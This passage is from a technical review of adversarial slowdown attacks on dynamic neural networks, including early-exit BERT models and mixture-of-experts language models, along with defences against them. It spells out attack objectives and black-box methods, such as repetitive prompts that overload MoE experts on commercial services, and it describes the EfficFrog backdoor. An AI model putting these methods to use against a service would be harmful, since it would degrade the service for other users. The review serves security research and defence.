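Here x is the original image, and F_i(x + v) is the list of probabilities that exit i gives for the altered image. The target ȳ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the m labels a probability of 1/m. L is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the exit's prediction equals the target. The sum runs over all the internal classifiers, because one confident exit is enough to stop the network. ‖v‖_∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and ε limits it to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

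With ten labels, a uniform prediction has a top probability of only 0.1 and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both the confidence rule and the entropy rule. DeepSloth approaches it in 30 steps of the form

v ← Π_ε [ v − α sign(∇_v Σ_i L(F_i(x + v), ȳ)) ]

The gradient ∇_v shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the sum. The attack moves every pixel the opposite way by a fixed amount α = 0.002, and Π_ε trims any change that exceeds the limit. The published formula has a plus sign before α, but with the usual cross-entropy a plus sign would push the predictions away from uniform.

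The table gives the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at the cautious setting.

| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| PGD on the final classifier | 0.79 | 29% |
| PGD averaged over all exits | 0.85 | 10% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, favouring the correct label | 0.02 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, favouring a wrong label | 0.01 | 4% |
| DeepSloth, one perturbation for each class | 0.47 | 35% |
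| DeepSloth, one perturbation for all images | 0.62 | 65% |

An efficacy of 0.01 means that nearly every image ran through the whole network, which took about four times the usual computation. The increase is smaller when early exits saved less computation before the attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the same network started with an efficacy of 0.39. DeepSloth reduced it to zero, which raised the average computation by a factor of only about 1.6.

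DeepSloth's objective doesn't reward wrong answers, but the attack still made accuracy collapse, which an operator would soon notice. The attacker can avoid this by shifting the target slightly towards the correct label. With this change, the network kept 81% accuracy and still lost nearly all its early exits.

### What the attack costs the attacker

Each of the 30 steps requires a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The attack adds less than one forward pass to the victim's computation, so the attacker does far more computation than the victim. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the attack unattractive, and they looked for a setting in which a missed exit does more harm.

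Hong and colleagues attacked a network split between a small device and a cloud server. The device runs the layers up to the first exit and sends an input to the cloud only if that exit fails the stopping rule. They used MSDNet, a network designed with early exits, and estimated that a round trip to a nearby server takes about 11 milliseconds. The device normally sent only 5% of CIFAR-10 images, for an average delay of 0.5 milliseconds, and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, for an average of 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.97% of Tiny ImageNet images, and both averages rose to about 11 milliseconds.

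The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5–5×" compares the delay added to each image with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends perturbing it, not with the victim's normal delay. The attack adds about 10.5 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Tiny ImageNet, or roughly 5 and 2 times the attacker's time. The victim's average delay rose by a factor of about 20 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet.

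Neither ratio is a good measure of the relative resources used, because the attacker's 2 milliseconds were on a powerful data-centre GPU, while the victim's added time was mostly spent waiting for the network connection. Extra traffic to the cloud can also delay other devices that share the server.

An attacker can save effort by computing one perturbation and adding it to every image. Hong and colleagues computed one in about 2 seconds from 250 training images. It reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.62, so the average image took over 50% more computation. At the looser threshold, efficacy fell only from 0.89 to 0.86, and MSDNet's fell by 0.04. The reusable attack is weaker than computing a perturbation for each image, and it is easier to notice because accuracy fell by 19 to 23 percentage points in these three cases.

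Perturbations also transfer to other networks. Images that Hong and colleagues crafted on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63, but images crafted on VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. An attacker who knew VGG-16's design and trained a copy on a tenth of the victim's data lowered its efficacy to 0.66, and one with half the data lowered it to 0.45. Training the copy on a different but similar collection of photographs gave 0.63. Images crafted on MSDNet also reduced the savings of a network that skips layers and has no internal classifiers from about 50% to 32%. These transferred attacks are much weaker than the white-box attack, which lowered efficacy to 0.01, but they still add a lot of computation.

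### Slowing down text classifiers

In 2023, three groups published slowdown attacks on multi-exit versions of BERT, an older language model that usually has 12 or 24 layers. An attacker can't change a word by 3%, as they could a pixel's value, so all three attacks search for small edits, such as a typo or a near-synonym. They first find the words that most affect when the model exits, then try replacements and keep those that delay the exit.

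Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, score each candidate sentence by

100 × P − L(F_P(x), ȳ)

where P is the number of the exit at which the network stops. The factor of 100 makes the exit position decide almost every comparison. When two candidates stop at the same exit, the second term favours the one whose prediction is closer to uniform, because a further edit is more likely to push it past that exit.

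The patience rule requires a slightly different approach, because exits that all give the same label 51% and the other 49% are almost uniform but still agree, so the network stops. When Zhang and colleagues combined DeepSloth's objective with their own search on a model that required three agreements, the average exit moved from layer 4.3 to only 5.5, compared with 9.2 using their own score.

*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents SAME, an attack that directly pushes neighbouring exits to disagree. SAME assigns each exit its own top label as the target, unless it has just assigned that label to the previous exit, in which case it uses the second choice. It combines this with a uniform target, and gives exponentially more weight to deeper layers that the input has not yet reached.

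SAME can change at most 10% of the words. On average, it removed about 80% of the speed gained from early exits. In the table, the speedup is the total number of layers divided by the average number the model runs, so a value of 1 means the exits skip no layers. TextFooler is an ordinary attack designed to cause wrong answers.

| Model and task | No attack | TextFooler | SAME, changing words |
|---|---|---|---|
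| BERT with an entropy rule, sentiment of reviews | 3.06 | 2.30 | 1.19 |
| ALBERT with a patience rule, detecting paraphrases | 3.45 | 2.53 | 1.32 |
| BERT with a patience rule, whether one sentence follows from another | 1.76 | 1.44 | 1.03 |
| RoBERTa with an entropy rule, detecting duplicate questions | 2.35 | 2.44 | 1.43 |

The largest drop in SAME's tables is from a speedup of 3.36 to 1.24, or about 2.7 times the usual computation, so the tables don't support a claim that it makes models up to five times slower. Zhang and colleagues report a worst case of 4.57 times for SlowBERT. On the model where SlowBERT was most effective, ordinary sentences exited after an average of 1.9 of the 12 layers, and altered ones after 9.0. Early exits had been saving much more computation on that model, so the attack had more savings to remove.

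These attacks also make the network less accurate. SlowBERT reduced accuracy on the sentiment task from about 90% to 64%, and SAME had a similar effect. The edits may have caused some of this drop by changing what the sentences meant.

### Slowdown as a side effect

Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary text attacks cannot slow these models much and sometimes speed them up. HotFlip, another attack designed to cause errors, raised the speedup of the RoBERTa model on duplicate questions from 2.35 to 7.78. Like PGD on images, it caused confident mistakes at the early exits.

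But attacks meant to cause wrong predictions can also slow a network. In the table, TextFooler increased computation by about a third on the first two models. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, found a larger effect on PastFuture, a stopping method that combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of later ones. TextFooler lowered its efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on a question-answering task, which meant about 60% more computation. Coalson and colleagues still call ordinary attacks ineffective at causing slowdowns, and attribute this result to PastFuture's sensitivity to any change in the input.

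Coalson and colleagues' own attack, WAFFLE, modifies TextFooler to push every exit towards a uniform prediction. It lowered PastFuture's efficacy on the same task to 0.07. It also worked against a patience rule that required six agreements. The uniform target had done poorly in Zhang and colleagues' test of a rule that required three, but a rule is easier to disrupt the more agreements it requires.

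They concluded that more complex stopping methods are more vulnerable, because PastFuture lost the most efficacy and the simple entropy rule the least. But PastFuture also started with the highest efficacy. On the paraphrase task, WAFFLE removed 74% of the entropy rule's efficacy, 75% of the patience rule's and 70% of PastFuture's. The entropy model was also built on BERT and the other two on ALBERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping method. Chen and colleagues found the entropy and patience rules about equally vulnerable.

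The slowdown was only weakly related to the number of edited words. Of 100 of the most effective WAFFLE texts, 84 had a subject and verb that no longer agreed, and 31 had a changed name. But ordinary attacks produce many of the same errors. Coalson and colleagues suggest that both kinds of attack create unfamiliar sentences, but that ordinary attacks make the model confident in a wrong label while WAFFLE makes it unsure of every label.

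### Attacking without access to the model

A network's response time can show where an input exited. Zhang and colleagues used this to attack a model without seeing its internals. They timed its answers to many ordinary sentences and grouped the times into clusters, one for each exit. They could then identify a new sentence's exit from its response time with over 85% accuracy, even at the later exits. On the model where SlowBERT worked best, this version of SlowBERT moved the average exit to 8.8, close to the 9.0 it reached with full access.

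The test ran on a single machine, where neighbouring exits differed by roughly 10 milliseconds. Over the internet, variations in network delay could easily hide such a difference, so the attacker would need repeated measurements. The search also took up to about 97 queries per sentence on average, and these queries add to the service's load. The attack is therefore efficient only if the attacker sends the finished sentence many times, which a service can counter by storing its answers.

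Crafting the text on another model avoids these queries, but the attacker has to choose a similar model. Coalson and colleagues' texts reduced PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.25 when the attacker crafted them on a separately trained copy of the same design. Texts transferred between BERT and ALBERT had almost no effect (0.22 to 0.21), even when both models used the same stopping rule. Coalson and colleagues also tested whether adding a single word to the start of every sentence would slow a model down. The most effective of the 1,000 words they tried reduced efficacy by 9%, or by 18% when repeated three times.

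All these text experiments used classifiers. Chen and colleagues point out that if a model that generates text has early exits, an attacker could make each token pass through more layers and also make the output longer. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines early exits in such models, but it tests the safety of their answers, which depends on the base model, rather than their speed.

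### Multi-exit networks with a hidden trigger

*The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (2023) describes EfficFrog, the backdoor for multi-exit networks mentioned earlier. Inputs without the trigger should need no extra computation, so an operator who sets the thresholds on clean data would still see the network save as much computation as expected.

The supplement to *The Dark Side* tests the EfficFrog backdoor at exit thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8, since a backdoor would be of little use if the operator could disable it by changing the threshold. It finds that EfficFrog significantly reduces efficiency where ordinary attacks do not. According to Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, EfficFrog needs only partial control of training, while a 2024 attack by Huang and colleagues that prevents early exits requires full control.

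### Defences designed for early exits

Adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial images, adds such images to the training data. Hong and colleagues tested it by training a VGG-16 on PGD images and then training its exits on PGD images, DeepSloth images or both. The table shows efficacy and accuracy before and after a DeepSloth attack.

| Attacked images used to train the exits | Clean images | Under DeepSloth |
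|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 0.77, 89% | 0.01, 13% |
| PGD | 0.61, 72% | 0.33, 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74, 72% | 0.44, 67% |
| Both | 0.61, 73% | 0.33, 70% |

Efficacy under attack ranged from 0.32 to 0.44 across all versions, including two more variants of PGD. Training the exits on DeepSloth images gave the best protection, although the attack still roughly doubled the average computation. This training also made the network more vulnerable to attacks on accuracy.

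Losing 17 percentage points of accuracy on clean images is a large drop to accept for this. An operator who cares mainly about accuracy would do better to switch off the exits and run every layer, because a slowdown attack of this kind can't then make the network any slower.

Adversarial training has had mixed results on text. Coalson and colleagues used altered sentences to train models that exit by a patience rule. Efficacy on unaltered sentences fell from 0.24 and 0.37 on two tasks to 0.04 on both, so low that the attack could barely reduce it further. When they lowered the patience from six agreements to two to restore early exits, one model kept an efficacy of 0.65 under attack, but it was right only 53% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

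Chen and colleagues had more success by fine-tuning on an equal mix of clean and altered text, then adjusting each model's threshold to restore its original speed. Without this defence, SAME reduced the average speedup across four combinations of model and task from 2.25 to about 1.2. Training on TextFooler sentences kept the average at 1.58 under attack. Training on sentences from SAME itself gave a higher average, about 1.8, but only because one model kept a speedup of 3.20. On the other three, TextFooler sentences worked slightly better. Chen and colleagues did not report the retrained models' accuracy alongside these speeds, so it is unclear whether the models lost accuracy on clean inputs, as Hong and colleagues' networks did.

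Another approach is to clean the input before it reaches the network. In *DefQ*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed doing this on small devices by compressing each image, with the rounding step (quantisation) tuned to remove the perturbation that delays the exit. This defence is suited to stopping attackers who don't know about the compression. An adaptive attacker could search for a perturbation that survives an approximation of the compression, so a convincing test of the defence has to include such attacks.

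For text, Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 altered sentences from each of two tasks. The average exit moved from layer 11.5 back to 7.5 on one task and from 9.6 to 7.1 on the other, and accuracy rose by 12 and 24 percentage points. Grammarly, a grammar checker, left the average exit almost unchanged. The edits can therefore be reversed, but correcting a sentence with a large language model takes far more computation than the few layers of BERT it saves, so a practical defence would need a much smaller model.

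Hong and colleagues suggested, but did not test, the less demanding measure of flagging users whose inputs miss the early exits more often than the clean data used to set the thresholds. It would probably catch someone who sends only DeepSloth images, but an attacker could mix these with ordinary ones or spread them over many accounts. An honest user with unusually difficult photographs would also look much the same as an attacker.

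## Attacks on layer skipping, halting, token pruning and adaptive solvers

Many networks vary their computation without exit classifiers. Some skip blocks of layers in the middle, some stop processing parts of an image, and some choose how many steps a calculation takes. In each of these designs, an internal value controls the amount of computation, so an attacker who can shift that value can increase the computation.

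### Gates that skip layers and channels

Layer skipping suits residual networks, in which a block of layers adds a correction to its input. If the network skips a block, the input passes on unchanged. A small gating network computes a value G_l(x) between 0 and 1 for block l, and the gate g_l is 1 if that value reaches a threshold τ and 0 if it doesn't. The next block then receives

x_{l+1} = g_l F_l(x_l) + (1 − g_l) x_l

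where x_l is the block's input and F_l(x_l) is its result if it runs. When g_l is 0, the network never computes F_l. SkipNet, a common test network, has 32 such gates and a threshold of 0.5. Other networks, such as ManiDP, put gates on channels, the separate filters within a layer, so that they run every layer but only part of each.

An attacker can't use gradients to increase an image's energy use directly, because energy use can only be measured by running the network on the image. *ILFO* (Haque et al., 2020) instead uses the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for energy. A gate's value changes smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker can adjust the pixels until closed gates open, with a penalty for visible changes. The attack made networks perform up to 100% of the operations they would otherwise have skipped.

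*GradAuto* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) identified two obstacles to this search. The slope jumps whenever a gate opens, because a whole block joins the calculation, and a change that opens one gate often closes another. GradAuto rescales the slope to a steady size and removes the part of each step that would push open gates towards closing. On a version of SkipNet whose gates had been tuned by reinforcement learning to skip more, rescaling alone raised the recovery from ILFO's 46.9% to 86.9%, and both changes together raised it to 88.9%.

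A recovery percentage doesn't show how much slower the network becomes. If the network normally saves a share s of its full computation, and the attack recovers a share r of that saving, then

amplification factor = 1 + r s / (1 − s)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the savings and ImageNet recovery rates that Pan and colleagues report.

| Network | Normal saving | Recovered by ILFO | Recovered by GradAuto | Extra operations under GradAuto |
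|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | 15% | 81% | 100% | 18% |
| SkipNet, tuned to skip more | 30% | 47% | 89% | 38% |
| ManiDP | 49% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

Complete success against SkipNet therefore adds less than a fifth to its computation. The same success against ManiDP nearly doubles it.

A later attack, *GradMDM* (Pan, Foo and colleagues, 2023), concentrates on the gates that are easiest to open. Suppose two gates have values of 0.4 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.5, and the attacker can raise the total by only 0.1. Splitting the increase evenly opens neither gate, while applying it all to the first gate opens that one. GradMDM's objective therefore raises each gate's value to the fourth power, which gives more weight to gates near the threshold. The attack restored 73.4% of the computation that the tuned SkipNet had saved, against 49.6% for ILFO, with smaller changes to the image. But the paper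 doesn't compare GradMDM with GradAuto, which had restored 87.0% at about the same image quality, so it is doubtful that GradMDM is stronger.

Like DeepSloth, GradMDM can slow a network while keeping most of its labels correct. The basic attack cut SkipNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 36.2%. When Pan and colleagues added a term that rewards correct classification, accuracy returned to 77.5% and the attack still restored 99.3% of the operations that skipping had saved. Crafting each image took about one second on a consumer GPU.

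Some gates are much harder to open. On CIFAR-10, GradMDM recovered only 30% of the tuned SkipNet's savings, and ILFO only 5%.

### Learning the energy use from outside

These attacks all require the gate values. Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022), in *EREBA*, used energy measurements instead. They ran each target network on 50,000 images, 20 times per image, on an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer for embedded devices. They then trained a second network, the estimator, to predict the energy use from the image. The attacker has full access to the estimator and can follow its slope to find a change δ that will

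minimise ‖δ‖ − c × EST(x + δ)

where EST is the predicted energy and c sets how much visible change the attacker accepts. A second version starts from noise and ignores appearance altogether.

The attack is black-box in that it doesn't need the network's weights. It needs a million runs and a way to measure the processor's power use. Someone who owns the same device as the victim could do this, but a customer of a remote service normally can't measure the server's power use.

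The 2,000% energy increase reported in EREBA's abstract comes from RANet, a network with early exits. BlockDrop, the only network in the study that skips blocks, used 68% more energy on CIFAR-10 with slightly altered photographs and 98% more with noise. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more labels, the increases were 17% and 27%.

It's also unclear how much the estimator contributed to the BlockDrop results. On CIFAR-10, its predictions had almost no correlation with the measured energy (r = 0.004). Just changing the contrast of the photographs raised energy use by 78%, although a person would notice the change. But among the less visible everyday distortions, the most effective was a blur, which added only 16%, so the estimator had probably learned something about which small changes matter.

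Knowing the target's design let the attacker raise its energy use further. Haque and colleagues trained their own BlockDrop network on the target's outputs, attacked it with ILFO, and sent the resulting images to the target. The target's energy use rose by 136%, twice the increase from EREBA's altered photographs.

Attacks transfer less reliably between different designs. The EREBA study tested ILFO images on 12 pairs of networks, some with early exits and some with skipped blocks. In just four pairs, more than half of the images raised the second network's computation and the average increase was more than half of that on the first. Transfer was also uneven in GradMDM, where images crafted for SkipNet undid 94% of ManiDP's computational savings but only 43% of the savings in a tuned version of SkipNet.

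### Defending the gates

Pan and colleagues tested three standard defences against GradMDM on the tuned SkipNet. Smoothing each image reduced the recovery from 73.4% to 49.0%, JPEG compression to 43.8%, and adversarial training to 39.2%. If the network normally saves 30% of its computation, as in the table above, these defences lower the extra work from about 31% to between 17% and 21%. The reduction is useful, but the tests don't include an attack optimised against the smoothing or compression. They also don't show how much accuracy and speed the defended network keeps on ordinary images.

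Haque and colleagues tried to detect EREBA's inputs before the network used much energy on them. A small classifier distinguished the inputs from ordinary photographs without error on 1,000 test images, which is unsurprising because they look like noise.

The slightly altered photographs required a different detector. It runs only an early part of the network and examines the gradients of the first layer's weights, which tend to be larger for ordinary inputs. For BlockDrop, the detector was right 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and added about 6% to the energy used on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100 it was right only 67% of the time, and its false alarms cut accuracy by 30%, which makes it useless there. The detector was also trained and tested on the same attack, so it may perform worse against others.

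### Halting scores that add up to a threshold

Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016 for recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. After each step n, the network produces a halting probability h_n. It stops at the first step N for which

h_1 + h_2 + … + h_N ≥ 1 − ε

The small constant ε, for example 0.01, lets the network stop after one step if the first halting probability is close to 1. An easy input should produce high halting probabilities, so the network should stop early.

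Suppose ε is 0.01, so the network stops once its halting probabilities sum to at least 0.99, and every step has the same halting probability h. If h is 0.35, the sum reaches 1.05 at the third step and the network stops. If an attacker lowers h to 0.20, the network takes 5 steps. At 0.10 it takes 10, and at 0.01 it takes 99. The number of steps is roughly 1/h, so a small reduction adds the most steps when h is already low. Lowering h from 0.35 to 0.34 adds no steps, while lowering it from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 49.

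The published tests use image networks with a fixed number of blocks, where a low sum can delay halting only until the last block. SACT applies the halting rule within each group of residual blocks. On ImageNet, GradAuto restored all of the computation that SACT had saved, GradMDM restored 99% and ILFO 91%. A-ViT, a vision transformer, keeps a separate sum for each token and stops processing a token when its sum reaches the threshold. With 12 blocks and ε = 0.01, a token reaches the last block if its first 11 scores average less than 0.09. GradMDM restored 95% of the computation that A-ViT had saved.

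Looped or recursive-depth language models pass text through the same group of layers several times, and could use a similar rule to choose the number of passes. Gu and colleagues describe no attack on such models in their 2026 review of conditional computation. The results on images are a poor guide to how vulnerable these models are, because an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than words.

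### Forcing a transformer to keep every token

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each one into a token. Dropping uninformative tokens can save a lot of computation, especially in attention. *DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) attacked three methods of choosing which tokens to drop: A-ViT's halting scores, ATS and AdaViT.

ATS scores each token by how strongly the classification token attends to it and by the size of its value vector, then scales the scores to sum to 1. It lays the scores end to end on a line from 0 to 1, places evenly spaced sampling points along the line, and keeps every token that at least one point lands on. With four tokens and sampling points at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, there are different outcomes for uneven and equal scores. If the scores are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first three points land on the first token and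 the last point lands on the second, so ATS keeps two tokens. If each score is 0.25, every point lands on a different token and ATS keeps all four.

The attacker therefore pushes the shares towards a uniform distribution in every block. DeepSloth also uses a uniform target, but for the label probabilities. DeSparsify changes the importance of the tokens and can leave the label unchanged, with a second term in its objective to preserve the model's original prediction.

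In each AdaViT block, a small decision network chooses whether to keep each token, each attention head (a separate part of the attention calculation) and each of the block's two main components. The attack pushes all these choices towards "keep". Against A-ViT, it pushes the running sum of each token's halting scores towards zero.

On ATS, the attack raised the number of operations by 74%, energy use by 72% and memory use by 37%. The similar increases in operations and energy matter because most studies of attacks on gates report only operations. Across the three methods, according to Gu and colleagues, DeSparsify raised operations by 44% to 100%.

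DeSparsify's strongest results come from changes made separately for each image, though it also tests single changes that work for a whole class or for every image. SlowFormer trains one patch that can be pasted onto any image and can cover as little as 2% of it. The paper reports that this patch pushes the same three methods towards their maximum computation. A reusable patch suits an attacker who can't process each camera frame before the victim does, but it is visible.

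Some language models save computation by skimming, which means dropping unimportant tokens as the text passes through the layers. No-Skim alters the text so that the model keeps these tokens, which raises the number of operations by a factor of 2 to 3. Skimming must therefore have been saving at least half to two-thirds of the model's computation.

### Forcing higher precision

An attacker can also make a network's operations use more time and memory without increasing their number. Dynamic quantisation handles most of a network's numbers at low precision to save time and memory, but switches to higher precision for inputs whose internal values rounding would distort too much. QuantAttack crafts images that make a vision transformer use high precision as much as possible. Gu and colleagues report that this increases running time, memory and energy use. A defender who counts only layers or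 tokens would miss the attack, because those numbers don't change.

### Solvers that choose their own step size

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) replaces the usual series of layers with a learned rule for how its internal state z changes continuously over time:

dz/dt = g_θ(z, t)

Here g_θ is a network with weights θ. To get an answer, a numerical solver starts from the input and follows this rule until a final time T, evaluating g_θ several times at each step. Large steps are accurate enough where the state changes smoothly, but the solver needs smaller ones where it changes abruptly.

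An adaptive solver chooses the step size h by computing each step with two methods of different accuracy and comparing the results. As *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) describes, the solver divides the difference by the error it is allowed to make. This gives an error estimate δ, and the solver updates the step size by

h ← h × δ^(−1/p)

where p is the order of the method, a measure of how quickly its error shrinks with smaller steps. If δ is 1, the step stays the same. With p = 5, an estimate of 32 halves the step, since 32^(−1/5) = 0.5, and the solver then needs about twice as many steps to cover the same time.

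In *AntiNODE*, Haque, Chen and colleagues (2023) crafted inputs that make the solver choose smaller steps. They tested the attack on two image datasets with three solvers and reported that efficiency fell by up to 335%. Efficiency can't fall by more than 100%, but Gu and colleagues give the figure as a 335% increase in latency, which would mean about 4.35 times the usual delay. The inputs also transferred to other solvers and architectures, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model.

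A fixed-step solver would take the same number of steps for every input, but it would lose automatic control over numerical error. It might also make the network more vulnerable to attacks that cause wrong answers. According to *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification*, earlier work found that neural ODEs resisted ordinary adversarial attacks only when they used adaptive solvers. That resistance may be partly or wholly illusory, because an adaptive solver can obscure the gradients that such attacks follow.

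### Lost savings and open-ended growth

All these designs use an easily computed internal score to control heavier computation, and their designers didn't build the score to resist manipulation. AdaViT's decision networks, for example, learn to save computation while preserving accuracy on ordinary images. ATS reuses attention weights that the transformer learned for another purpose, and a solver's error estimate comes from numerical analysis and involves no training. Nothing in these methods penalises a score for changing greatly when a few pixels change slightly.

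As with early exits, a network that skips blocks, channels or tokens can do little more work than the full model, which limits the damage an attack can do. If the network normally saves a share s of its computation, the amplification factor can't exceed about 1 / (1 − s). This limit is 1.18 for SkipNet and would be 10 for a network that saved 90%. The operator can measure it without knowing any attack, by turning off skipping and timing the full model.

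A separate search is needed to find how close an attacker can push a model to the limit on computation. Chen, Haque and colleagues (2022) point out that tests for wrong answers don't show this, because a misclassified input needn't be slow. Their testing tool, DeepPerform, trains a generator to produce computationally demanding inputs, so that developers can find them before releasing the model.

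Recurrent networks with a halting rule and adaptive solvers have no full model to limit how much computation an attack can cause. Each halving of the halting probability roughly doubles the number of steps, and a solver can keep shrinking its steps. AntiNODE's 335% is therefore the largest increase its search found, and a better search might find more. The operator has to set a maximum number of steps and decide what happens when an input reaches it. A recurrent network can answer from its current state, but a solver that stops before time T hasn't finished the calculation that defines the model's answer.

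## Overloading the experts of a mixture-of-experts model

An attacker can slow down a mixture-of-experts model by steering most of the work to experts on the same processor, so that all the other processors have to wait for it. This adds delay without adding to the total computation. An attacker usually can't make the model use more experts per token, whereas an attack on early exits makes an input use more layers.

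### How the router chooses experts

For a token with internal state h, the router gives each of the N experts in a layer a score:

s = softmax(W h)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score:

y = Σ_{e in top k} s_e E_e(h)

Here E_e(h) is the output of expert e. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, uses 2 of 8 experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

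During training, a router can come to favour a few experts, because choosing an expert reinforces the choice. With a model of just two experts, Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, shows that strong enough feedback makes the balanced state unstable. Developers usually counter this with a balancing loss, which they add to the ordinary training loss:

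L = N Σ f_e P_e

For each batch of training text, f_e is the fraction of tokens that go to expert e, and P_e is the expert's average score. With one expert per token, L is 1 when the router uses all experts equally, and N when it sends every token to one expert with full confidence. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that weighting this loss more heavily evens out the routing but can harm the model when it conflicts with the experts' specialisation. Another method adds a bias to each expert's score. After each batch, it lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

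Both methods balance the load on average, but not necessarily for a particular input. Suppose a layer has four experts and uses one per token. Half of each training batch is about law and goes to experts 1 and 2, while the other half is about cooking and goes to experts 3 and 4. Each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the balancing loss is 1. A request entirely about law still sends all its tokens to experts 1 and 2, giving each twice a balanced share. The balancing loss for that request would be 2, but a deployed model normally runs with a fixed router and doesn't use this loss.

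Well-trained models do load their experts unevenly. In *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism*, Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on mathematical conversations, with its 32 experts spread over eight GPUs. In the most uneven layers, one expert received up to 20% of the tokens and one GPU received 30 to 35%. A balanced load would give each expert about 3% and each GPU 12.5%. They consider mild imbalance a natural result of specialisation.

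### Waiting for the busiest processor

Under expert parallelism, each processor sends its tokens to the processors that hold their chosen experts. Those processors run the experts on the tokens and send the results back.

Take 1,024 tokens, two active experts per token, and eight experts placed in pairs on four processors. The router makes 2,048 assignments, so a balanced load is 512 per processor. If every token picks the same two experts and one processor holds both, that processor gets all 2,048 assignments, or 4 times its balanced load. If the two experts sit on different processors, each of those gets 1,024, or 2 times the balanced load. With a random placement, a given pair ends up together one time in seven, so the average factor is

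(1/7) × 4 + (6/7) × 2 ≈ 2.3

Time grows more slowly than load. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ISER-MoE*, timed the expert stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, on eight GPUs. With R as the busiest GPU's load divided by the average, the stage took about

513 + 1,051 R microseconds

A balanced load (R = 1) therefore takes 1,564 microseconds. Doubling the busiest GPU's load raises this to 2,615 microseconds, 1.67 times as long. The delay a user sees grows by a smaller factor, because it also includes attention and other steps that don't depend on the routing.

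### Concentrating the load without access to the model

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *RepetitionCurse*, first posted in December 2025, that an outsider can cause this imbalance with highly repetitive text. The router chooses experts based on each token's internal state. Repetitive text gives tokens nearly identical states in every layer, so the router keeps choosing the same experts. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or knowledge of the router. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and found the weakness in all of them. On the two models they examined more closely, neither input length nor the system prompt made much difference.

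The attack slows the stage in which a model reads the prompt, so Huang and colleagues measured the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. They ran the models on their own GPUs with batches of 16,384 tokens and replaced half or all of the ordinary requests in each batch with hostile ones. The table shows the delay relative to a batch of only ordinary requests.

| Model | Active experts | GPUs | Half the requests hostile | All hostile |
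|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 8 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1 of 16 | 8 | 1.50 | 1.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 8 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 32 | 1.53 | 2.15 |

The attack does more damage when an operator spreads the experts over more processors, because each processor's share of the tokens under balanced routing shrinks while the favoured experts still receive every token. Huang and colleagues therefore advise operators to limit the number of processors in a group. But operators use large groups to fit large models into memory and to process more tokens at once.

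The smallest share of hostile requests in these tests was half, which is a large share of a busy service's traffic. When every request in a batch is hostile, the batch affects honest users only by making them wait for it to finish.

Gu and colleagues give the increase on Mixtral-8x7B as 3.06 times, but this number comes from a different test, in which Huang and colleagues sent 100 repetitive and 100 ordinary prompts of the same length to commercial services. Mixtral took an average of 25.8 seconds to begin answering the repetitive prompts and 5.3 seconds for the ordinary ones, a ratio of about 4.9. The 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

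Routing may not explain all of that difference. For Kimi-Linear, another tested model, the lower bound on the commercial service was 4.73, but the delay on Huang and colleagues' own hardware rose by a factor of only 1.63, even with 32 GPUs. The services' hardware and scheduling are unknown, and other factors, such as how they queue or cache requests, may affect the two kinds of prompt differently. The controlled figure of 2.48 is therefore better evidence of how much uneven routing slows Mixtral.

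Huang and colleagues also calculated how the attack would affect a service that promises to return the first token within a set time for 99% of requests. If every delay grew by a factor of 2.48, only 86.4% of requests would meet the deadline under one real distribution of request lengths, and 96.2% under another. But the 2.48 applies to batches containing only hostile requests, so the calculation overstates the effect on a service that handles both hostile and ordinary requests.

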